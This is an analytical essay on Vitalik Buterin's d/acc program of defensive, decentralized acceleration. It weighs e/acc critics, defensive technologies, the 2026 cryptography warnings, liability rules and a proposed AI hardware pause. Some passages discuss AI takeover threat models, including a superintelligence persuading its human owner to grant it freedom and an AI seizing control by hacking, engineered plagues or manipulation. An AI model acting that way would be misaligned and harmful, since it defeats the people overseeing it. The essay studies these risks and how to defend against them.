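# d/acc: Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive, decentralized acceleration of technology

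## The 2023 essay and the positions it answered

d/acc is a program for speeding up technology selectively. Its supporters want faster progress, above all on tools that help people protect themselves and on tools that spread power instead of gathering it in a few hands. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in November 2023 in a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and Buterin let the "d" stand for several words at once: defense, decentralization, democracy, differential.

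Buterin, who comes from Russia, co-founded Ethereum at 19. Ethereum is the second most valuable blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. Buterin has since written widely on how people govern technologies and institutions, drawing on years of trying to keep Ethereum out of any one group's control.

### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that technology, built by free markets, lifts people out of misery, and he attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and he counted deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as a form of murder.

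The manifesto was close in spirit to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement which holds that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as markets allow. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, started the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He grounds it in thermodynamics in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023. Verdon argues that living things persist by capturing free energy and giving off heat, and that arrangements of matter that do this better become exponentially more likely. He concludes that physics favors a civilization that grows. Even if the physics is right, it only describes which systems tend to persist, and people might fare badly inside them. Fridman raised an argument from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection may favor AIs over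 humans. Verdon answered that the market does the selecting and will favor AIs that are useful to people, much as people bred wolves into dogs.

Others wanted AI to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. That autumn the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with many co-authors, asked for independent audits of laboratories, a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and legal liability for foreseeable harm.

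Then, on November 17, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The company had a nonprofit board so that somebody could overrule the profit motive if the technology became dangerous. Buterin thought the intention was good but the outcome was an "abject failure". Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, quotes his complaint that the structure gave power to an unaccountable board of five, which acted on secret information and refused to explain itself until employees threatened to quit. Verdon drew a similar lesson, that a couple of board members had enough power to bring the organization down.

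### Differential technological development

Buterin's central idea predates this quarrel. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of nature or of other technologies. The principle requires only that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, not that anyone stop a technology for good. For example, a way of making vaccines quickly is far more useful if it exists before somebody engineers a virus than if it arrives a decade later.

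Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned this into a policy principle in 2022. They distinguished several ways one technology can lower the risk from another. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less likely to go wrong. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as low-emission power does when it replaces coal.

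Buterin adopted all of this and added a concern about who controls the development of technology. Bostrom's principle applies equally whether one ministry or a million engineers change the order in which technologies arrive. Buterin objects to "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope for the best. So he asks both whether a technology lowers risk and whether people can use it without depending on a large central actor. A global surveillance network that caught every maker of bioweapons would satisfy Bostrom's principle but not Buterin's. The essay applies the idea to physical, biological, digital and informational defense.

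### Benefits, the AI exception and concentrated power

A drawing near the top of the essay summarizes Buterin's position. It shows a person on a road with danger behind and a fork ahead, where some paths lead to good places and others to bad ones. Standing still is therefore dangerous, and so is taking the wrong path. Opponents of technology, as Buterin sees them, believe that safety lies behind and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and only one road ahead, leading to utopia.

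Buterin bases his case for advancing technology at all on the benefits it has brought so far. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century in rich and poor countries. The world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the rise from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure is much larger. He concludes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He also argues that fear of growth has hurt people, and blames the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s for inspiring China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

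Two days after the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen published a commentary, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He shares the unease about slowing down but warns against equating technological progress with human progress. Sometimes people advance by giving up a technology, as they did with asbestos and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. The chart shows that technology has been good on average over a period that civilization survived, so it cannot measure a danger that would end civilization.

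Buterin thinks AI may be that kind of danger, and here he disagrees with the accelerationists. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said the risk looks different depending on what AI is compared to. History is reassuring if AI is like the printing press, but if it is a new kind of mind, the precedents are species that met a more capable species, which often ended badly for the weaker one. Buterin calls extinction, the most extreme outcome, a speculative hypothesis and tells readers to be wary of such hypotheses, but he also fears a future in which humans survive as pets. He compares humans giving orders to a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave, and asks how long the adult would need to talk the child into signing a paper granting freedom.

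Nielsen found the argument plausible but too quick, because people still run chess even though it is fiercely competitive and computers play it far better than they do. This example is reassuring only to the extent that the rest of life resembles chess. Human players keep their championship because the organizers bar machines from it, and nobody is in a position to bar them from commerce or war.

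Some early readers missed how seriously Buterin took the risk from AI. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, praised him for giving "short shrift" to science-fiction fantasies of destructive AI. A few months later Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9%, down slightly from 10%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, called this almost the most inconvenient number to hold. Racing ahead looks sensible if the chance is one in 10,000 and insane if it is one in two, but around one in ten, neither full speed nor a halt is clearly right. This helps to explain the appeal of a program that redirects the work.

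Besides rogue AI, Buterin warns that AI could concentrate power, a danger that many safety proposals would make worse. Rulers have always needed many helpers, and distance and limited attention kept central power in check. Modern transport weakened the limit of distance, which Buterin sees as partly responsible for the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI may remove the limit of attention. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and a political elite of 500, or a board of five, might control a country with similar tools. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian government already lets protests go ahead, then identifies the participants with cameras and facial recognition and sends people to their doors at night. Robot armies would remove another check, because dictators still need soldiers who are willing to march.

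He backed this premise with polls of his own followers. Buterin asked whether they would rather see a technology too dangerous to leave open to everyone monopolized by one body or delayed by ten years for all. He asked on three platforms about three possible monopolists, and respondents chose delay every time. Later in the essay he gives the results for AI. Majorities preferred the delay in all nine cases, whether the monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, and by at least two to one in seven of them. He concludes that people do not trust any specific institution with such a monopoly.

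The polls are weak evidence of public opinion. The main fault, as Nielsen pointed out, is that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so they naturally oppose central control. The question also presented a ten-year delay for everyone as a way to avoid central control, but somebody would have to enforce the delay, and respondents did not have to say who.

Buterin has a better argument for the same premise that does not depend on the polls. He told 80,000 Hours that libertarians are not alone in distrusting authority, because governments distrust one another too. Many countries ban centralized American technology partly because they fear American spying. He asks people who could accept their own government as the world's sole controller of AI to imagine rolling dice to decide which major government gets the role. He faults the accelerationists on similar grounds.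 Unchained reports that he objects to their enthusiasm for military technology because they assume the strongest power will reliably be one of the good guys.

### Can anyone steer better than the market?

Accelerationists dispute the remaining premise most directly. Buterin holds that the world invests too much in some directions of technology and too little in others, and that "maximize profit" will not lead to the good directions without "active human intention". He cites smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Technology caused these problems and better technology helped to cure them, but only because people set out to cure them and coordinated their efforts.

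Nielsen calls this pattern, in which worse threats draw stronger responses, a governance feedback loop. He thinks it could fail because it needs time, and each of these cures came after years of visible damage. There may also be "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could wreck civilization, that are trivial to make once somebody knows how, and that nobody can govern except by staying ignorant of them. If no such recipes exist, he finds d/acc very sensible; otherwise, he considers it a good start that doesn't address the long-run problem.

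Verdon objects on different grounds. He thinks the market does better than deliberate steering, even at producing safety. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he argues that customers do not want unreliable AI and that whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, so the market will select for reliable systems. He expects auditing firms to appear because buyers need them. He calls it arbitrary to require that a third of research budgets go to safety, since companies will spend what reliability requires. He also argues that regulation tends to come from the incumbents it is supposed to restrain, and he fears it could end in a government-backed AI cartel. These arguments rest on his view that civilization is too chaotic for anyone to forecast, so the sensible course is to keep many competing approaches alive and let the system adapt.

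Much of this is persuasive about ordinary product safety. It is weaker on harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Verdon says that companies and consumers will not put money into things that have negative utility "to them", but a product can serve its owner well and injure everyone else. His remedy is liability. However, courts and legislatures have to write the liability rules, and liability cannot deter a harm larger than the defendant's assets, let alone one that leaves no one alive to sue. Verdon also does not leave the direction of technology wholly to the market. He campaigns for open-source AI, and he founded his company, Extropic, partly to loosen the hold of a few suppliers on AI hardware. These are deliberate choices about which technology to advance, made to spread power, and Buterin could endorse them.

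Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether competition alone will keep power spread out. Verdon expects AI to improve along one exponential curve, with open-source models close behind the leaders. Buterin replies that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. He told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening.

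Buterin answers the charge that nobody is fit to steer by arguing that steering need not mean a central authority. Ideas about what is worth building shape behavior, as laws do, and he thinks the people who build AI are "very far from profit-maximising actors". Many of them want to be the one who saves the world. The safety movement has mostly told such people to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. Buterin would tell them to build profitable things but be much choosier about which. He presents d/acc as "a subspecies of e/acc" that is more selective and intentional. Andreessen was among those who shared the essay approvingly.

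Verdon and Buterin debated the matter in 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. According to a brief report by Coinlive, Buterin said that reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He also questioned whether humanity is able to choose the eight-year path. This concedes a good deal to Verdon, whose case rests more on whether anyone can steer the technology than on whether steering it is desirable.

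Nielsen points out that Buterin does not explain in the essay how incentives should change. Safety and security are in many respects public goods. Everyone benefits from them whether or not they paid, so private firms supply too little of them. Appealing to builders' values does not change those incentives. Nielsen mentions a carbon price as an example of a measure that does, and floats a tax on AI harms. His most telling case is the Covid-19 vaccines, a very clear example of defensive technology. Their makers captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

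## Which technologies count as defensive and decentralized

The 2023 essay gave d/acc several meanings and many examples, but no single test. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) supplied one. A technology qualifies if it shifts the offense/defense balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. The offense/defense balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to protect against the attack. A $20 lock that takes a burglar an hour to defeat shifts the balance toward the defender, and a cheap gadget that opens every lock shifts it back.

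Buterin explains the definition by removing one element at a time. Without defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. He associates this version with people who are excited about decentralized AI but think little about what others might do with it. Some of them call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Spreading powerful tools widely may stop one faction from ruling everyone, but where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually someone offers to protect them and keeps that role permanently. Wide distribution among humans also doesn't help if AIs end up with more power than humans as a whole.

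Without decentralization, defensive technology means safety through central control. The extreme case is a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He cites Covid-19, when experiments funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash. The WHO example is stronger than the first, since scientists still dispute the origin of the virus. The WHO's mistake about transmission misdirected precautions in many countries at once.

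Without acceleration, d/acc becomes a general slowdown or degrowth. Buterin thinks this gives up too many benefits and cannot last, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation. In the same essay he proposes an emergency pause on AI hardware, so he accepts slowing down as a temporary measure but not as a permanent policy.

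The test makes it clearer what Buterin rejects than what he accepts. Defense and decentralization both come in degrees, and he offers no rule for trading one against the other. The Covid-19 vaccines were highly defensive, but a handful of companies controlled them. Buterin would prefer vaccines that any well-equipped clinic could make from published instructions. The test is little help to someone who has to choose today between a good proprietary vaccine and an unfinished open one.

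### Does easy defense keep societies free?

Buterin thinks defensive technology makes decentralization possible. If a small community can easily hold off a larger one, it can govern itself as it likes. Otherwise, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

His examples come from geography. Switzerland leaves much of its government to cantons and referendums, and its mountains helped it survive among far larger neighbors. Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia, sheltered people from the lowland kingdoms for centuries. The Mongolian steppe, by contrast, is open grassland with few places to hide, and its mounted armies built the largest land empire in history.

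The mechanism is plausible, but a few well-chosen landscapes do not establish it. Mountains also helped Ethiopia and Nepal keep out foreign armies for long periods, although Italy occupied Ethiopia from 1936 to 1941. They did not free the people inside. Emperors ruled Ethiopia, and the Rana family ruled Nepal as autocrats for a century. Even Switzerland fell to French troops in 1798, and Swiss men did not grant women the federal vote until 1971.

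Buterin concedes part of this when he says he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles strongly favored defense, since a few dozen soldiers in one could hold off an army. But only a lord could afford one, and it protected him from his own peasants as well as from his rivals. The argument therefore also requires that ordinary people be able to own and operate the defense themselves, which matters as much as the offense/defense balance.

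### The four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four domains. Two concern the physical world, one at large scale and the other at the scale of microbes. The other two concern information, and he separates them by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about a thief who empties a digital wallet, so protection against such theft is cyber defense. People often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, so he calls protection against falsehoods information defense.

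For physical defense, Buterin puts more weight on resilient infrastructure than on weapons. Rooftop solar panels with batteries keep a house running when an enemy or a storm takes down the grid, and their owner needs nobody's permission to use them. The satellite internet service Starlink kept much of Ukraine online after the Russian invasion. It is plainly defensive but less decentralized, because one company decides where it works.

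Clean indoor air is the leading example in biological defense. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light remove airborne pathogens even before anyone has identified them, and air filters have no obvious use as weapons.

Buterin often cites zero-knowledge proofs as a tool for cyber defense. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A citizen could prove to a website that she holds a valid passport and is over 18 without disclosing her name, so the website would not collect personal data worth stealing.

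Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is his main case of information defense. Users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win, so the algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it models each rating like this:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

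The algorithm infers the viewpoint numbers from past ratings, and nobody labels users as left or right. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for that camp's high ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. X displays the note only if the score passes a threshold. A single company runs the system, but it publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can check the results. Because the system requires agreement between camps, false claims on the most divisive subjects often get no note.

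In 2025 Buterin added a "survive vs thrive" axis to the d/acc chart. He had noticed that tools for getting through a crisis often resemble tools for living better. Cheap medical imaging can find dangerous clots and can also help connect brains to computers. Methods that let hostile groups agree on a fact-check resemble pol.is, a tool that helps cooperative groups find common ground. The axis gives d/acc a positive goal beyond safety. It also makes the program less selective, because the builder of almost any useful technology can claim that it fits somewhere on the chart.

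### A worked example: the pandemic of 2042

*d/acc: one year later* includes a short story about how these technologies might work together. In 2042 a new virus appears, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Within a day of the virus being sequenced, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special and rely on filtered air. About 60% follow a basic protocol: they wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over two months later, although the disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

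Buterin gives no transmission figures, so this estimate of how effective the precautions in his story must be uses assumed ones. Suppose each case infects 3 others in ordinary conditions and clean air lowers this to 2. Suppose also that 60% of people take precautions, which block a share *b* of the transmission that would otherwise pass through them. Each case then infects 2 × (1 − 0.6*b*) others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1, so the precautions must block over 83% of that transmission, which would be hard to achieve with a mask and a beeping tester. If they protect equally well against infecting others and against becoming infected, about 59% in each direction is enough.

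Without clean air, the same 60% cannot stop the outbreak. Even if their precautions were perfect, each case would infect 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others among the remaining 40%, and the outbreak would keep growing. For 60% participation to work, clean air must bring the number of infections per case below 2.5 before anyone takes precautions. Measles causes 12 to 18 infections per case in a population without immunity, so filters would need to stop about four fifths of transmission or more.

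The arithmetic supports Buterin's preference for passive defense, since filters protect even people who don't follow the news. But much depends on installing good ventilation in millions of schools, offices and restaurants before an outbreak, which probably means requiring it in building codes. These codes need not concentrate much power, since a local government can write them, but they would still force building owners to comply.

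### Weapons and tools with two uses

Buterin wants tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect", so that nobody has to assume the good guys are in charge. Ukraine's naval drones show how hard this standard is to apply. Ukraine had almost no warships when Russia invaded in 2022. It used missiles and cheap, remotely steered boats full of explosives to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea and reopen its own ports to grain ships. Ukraine defended its coast against a stronger country with a technology that many countries could copy.

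The Houthi movement in Yemen copied the idea. In June 2024 it hit the cargo ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea with an explosive boat, and the ship sank. Drone boats make it harder for anyone to control the sea, which helps anyone who wants to stop trade as much as it helps a country facing a naval invasion. Whether drone boats count as defensive depends on the target, and d/acc is supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

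Buterin is even more cautious about military technology because he considers militaries the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence ends in disaster. They are willing to do frightening things, make mistakes easily and tend to be exempt from safety rules. This is a reason to prefer solar panels to drone boats, but it gives little guidance to a country already under attack, which needs weapons to defend itself.

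Tools that find flaws in software raise a different problem, because attackers and defenders run the same tool on the same code. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that as both sides invest more in such tools, the advantage can go first to the attacker and later to the defender.

In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them, and the defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed. That leaves 9 flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds 50%, and 9 again if each finds 90%. As both sides' tools improve, the program therefore becomes more dangerous at first and then safer.

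The second half of that curve depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only half, attackers have about 10 usable flaws at the first level, 38 at the second and 50 at the third, and the advantage never returns to the defenders. So a flaw-finding tool favors defense only where people can fix flaws about as fast as machines find them.

### Software flaws and proofs in 2026

Most software is full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers the standard defenses against cyberattacks no longer sufficient. An attacker needs only one unpatched bug. After a bug is found, someone still has to write and test a patch, and users then have to install it.

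Formal verification could remove the race altogether. A programmer writes a mathematical proof that a certain kind of flaw cannot occur, rather than hunting for flaws one at a time, and a small, trusted program checks each step. The work used to be so slow that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that bombards programs with unusual inputs to make them crash. The proofs cover every input up to a set size, rather than only the inputs a test tries, and they apply to the compiled code that a computer runs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to patch some of them before a proof was possible.

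This is the best evidence so far for Buterin's optimism about cyber defense. Attackers learn from a completed proof only that they should look for flaws elsewhere. A single company's model wrote the proofs, but anyone can run the checker, so users do not need to trust Anthropic. However, the guarantees are narrow. A typical one rules out memory errors in a single-threaded test program. It does not protect against a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password, or against weaknesses in the mathematics behind an encryption method.

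### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Cryptography is the model for d/acc's cyber defense because breaking it takes far more computation than using it. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet and most cryptocurrencies, the private key is a huge number, and the public key is a point on a curve computed from that number. Computing the public key takes a fraction of a second, but recovering the private key from it takes about 2^128 steps on a common 256-bit curve with the best published methods, which is more than any organization could perform.

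On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that should also resist quantum computers. Its advisory, quoted at length in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), warned more strongly that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat".

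Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that the problem was in the underlying mathematics and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected, and they promised to move their own systems over in the first half of 2027. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods.

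All more specific claims are inferences or come from anonymous sources. Tsai also quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, who concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing. According to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026), the New York Times then cited unnamed people who said Anthropic had found an elliptic-curve flaw in October and OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) adds that the finding does not establish a breach of Bitcoin or any bank.

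In October, Buterin warned that AI could weaken cryptography (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). On December 6 he went further than any official had, warning that BLS12-381, the curve used for signatures by the computers that run Ethereum, was "no longer comfortably safe" and "maybe within nation-state reach" (Torpey, 2026, *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography*). Buterin said he was relying on rumor from informal networks that had been right before. Ian Miers, a co-inventor of the cryptocurrency Zcash, had heard the same thing third-hand.

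The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, issued a separate warning that day about another curve, BN254. The privacy service Tornado Cash uses BN254 to check withdrawals, and within about three hours users withdrew more than 5,000 ETH, worth roughly $7.4 million. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, thought it legitimate to warn users but complained that the foundation had named "no attack, no cost, no security level". He traced Buterin's low estimate of BN254's strength to a public challenge site that had not accepted any attacks. No public evidence connects BN254's problems to the laboratories' findings.

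Even the official statements give reason to doubt that a defensive technology will always stay defensive. Cryptography favored defenders for decades because nobody knew a shortcut for breaking it, and a discovery can suddenly change that. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and upgrading the encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

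The episode also concentrated knowledge. The two laboratories and the US government know what is wrong, and some other companies have had briefings. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed one briefing in a post that Tsai quotes, but said he could not yet give all the details. Other people who maintain public encryption have to guess. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA doing so. Secrecy allows time for repairs, so the companies' caution is reasonable, but it leaves everyone else trusting a small group that acts on secret information, which Buterin set out to avoid.

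### Open and verifiable technology

Buterin proposes replacing trust in people with things anyone can check. In 2025 he had already listed formal verification and sandboxing among the advances that make much better security possible. Sandboxing confines a program so that a flaw in it cannot spread. He says Ethereum developers spent the five weeks before his December warning reworking the plan so that they can adopt hash-based cryptography as soon as possible. A hash function scrambles data into a short fingerprint, and signatures built on it do not need elliptic curves.

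They also avoid lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic published a separate result on lattices in the same week. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the result breaks nothing in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in two of the standards over the long run. But hash-based signatures are larger and harder to combine than signatures on BLS12-381, a curve Ethereum chose partly because thousands of its signatures combine into a single short one.

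In September 2025 Buterin set out a broader program in an essay on openness and verifiability. In the version that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC published, he argues that the mere possibility of a back door makes people ask whether somebody they trust built the product, which divides the world into camps. He therefore wants software, hardware and biological technology to be open source and, ideally, for users to be able to check that what they received matches the published design. ForkLog's *Ethereum Co-Founder Advocates for Open Systems in Healthcare and Finance* (2025) lists health care, finance and government as the areas where he thinks this matters most.

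CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin says blockchain privacy is critical to humanity’s future* describes the tools Buterin has in mind: zero-knowledge proofs, formally verified hardware and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Buterin admits that they reduce speed and disrupt existing business models, so he would use them first where trust matters more than performance, as in secure messaging and medicine.

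The December warnings complicate this list. Many zero-knowledge proofs run on elliptic curves, including BN254, but Ethereum can move to existing versions that need only hash functions. Fully homomorphic encryption has no such alternative, because all the practical schemes rely on lattices. Hardware is an even harder problem, because very few people can open a chip and confirm that the factory built what the designer published, whereas anyone with a computer can check a proof about software.

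## What d/acc says about superintelligence

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin wrote that the argument he found most compelling against his 2023 essay came from critics in the AI safety community. They thought that artificial general intelligence might be three years away, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, another three. Clean air, verified software and open vaccines all take a long time to spread. That would hardly matter if superintelligence were half a century away, but on the critics' schedule most of the defenses would arrive too late. Accelerating good technology would therefore not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology with rules that powerful people would resent.

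In the essay's plan for superintelligence, people would first build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents. They would then tighten the feedback between human and machine with virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. The eventual superintelligence would closely combine machines and people, so nobody would have to control a separate, smarter being.

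This proposal doesn't explain why anyone would choose to merge humans with AI. A company that takes the human out of the loop gets a faster and cheaper product. Brain implants need surgery and clinical trials, while a more autonomous agent may need only another training run. The merger also helps only if it happens before somebody builds a superintelligence separate from humans. Buterin admitted that he had offered little beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So in January 2025 he asked what regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

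### Who should pay when an AI does harm

Buterin was wary of rules that fit only the technology of the day. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who said it threatened open-source AI, because it covered only the largest models. But the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them, so a rule based on training cost would have missed much of this work.

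Buterin preferred liability, which lets victims sue over damage whatever technology caused it. He thinks holding users liable creates the best incentives, since they decide what the AI does. A user who must pay for the damage will want a system that responds to instructions, which Buterin calls a "mecha suit" for the mind, and will avoid one that pursues its own goals. Many users are poor or anonymous, but Buterin argues that a developer's average customer is neither, so developers would still want to sell something safe. He accepts that somebody with more money should share the liability.

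Deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service, have the money and can watch how customers use it. They are harder to find when people run an open-source model on their own machines, but Buterin considered this tolerable because he expected the most powerful models to be closed. Developers have the most influence over how a model behaves, but they can't foresee every use, and other people can retrain an open model to do what its developers forbade. Heavy developer liability could also push companies to close their models, demand identity documents or shut out whole countries. Buterin's compromise is a kind of tax on control. People who build things they don't control have no extra obligations, while those who keep control must use some of it for public purposes.

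Buterin's most unusual proposal would make owners of equipment liable for harm an AI causes after taking it over. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would be liable too. This would give everyone who runs a server or a DNA synthesizer a reason to secure it. It would also punish victims of hacking for having weak security, and a small hospital cannot judge whether its network would resist a superintelligence. Compulsory insurance might help, because insurers can inspect equipment and charge careless owners more.

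Buterin concedes that none of these liability rules would reach militaries. They also don't solve the problem, raised earlier, that a court cannot collect damages larger than the defendant's assets. That problem matters least for liability on equipment owners, because the threat of lawsuits over ordinary break-ins would improve security before any catastrophe.

### A pause button for AI hardware

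If liability proved too weak, Buterin would turn to hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. In one version, every industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Once published, the same signatures would work on every machine in the world, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centers running while stopping another's.

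Consumer devices would be exempt, partly to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. Buterin also sees the nuisance of fetching a weekly signature as a safeguard, because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their own devices. He contrasts his plan with export controls, which depend on trusting one's own side, and with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

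The time a cut buys depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If it grows *g*-fold a year, developers need this long to make up for a *k*-fold cut:

years = log *k* / log *g*

A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the hardware, so *k* is 10. If *g* is 4, developers then need 1.7 years to get back to where they were, or 3.3 years after a 99% cut. If AI speeds up its own development and *g* rises to 10, the same cuts delay them by only one and two years, respectively. Even these delays might matter a lot, because Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

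The button would also take years to become effective. Machines built before the rule would lack the chip, so the pause could not stop them. If the stock of AI hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, all new machines carry the chip and no old ones retire, the share without it falls to about 10% after 2.5 years and about 1% after five. If manufacturers had started in January 2025, the 90% cut would have become possible in mid-2027. A government that ordered the chips only after a clear warning would probably be too late.

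Requiring all three signatures makes the pause easy to trigger, because any one body can stop everything by declining to sign. Each body could also use this veto over a huge industry to extract concessions. If two signatures were enough, no single body could do this, but two complacent ones could keep the machines on over the third's objections. Buterin's choice makes sense if failing to stop is the worse mistake. It does concentrate a good deal of power, but that power is limited to halting everyone at once.

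Buterin calls both liability and the pause flawed stopgaps. He estimates that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do now. The pause's all-or-nothing design makes it harder to exempt a military, but a determined state could still build its own chips. Even so, in a December 2025 comment he favored the ability to pause over a blunter measure, a ban on new data centers. A ban would have immediate drawbacks and leave every existing machine running, while the ability to pause has few drawbacks until someone uses it.

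### Could defenders hold out?

A pause only helps if people use the time well. Buterin would build defenses against an AI that tried to take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they object that defense would have to work in every relevant domain. If defenders had a 90% chance of holding in each of four domains, independently, they would hold in all four only 66% of the time. A clever attacker would also look for a domain they had not defended.

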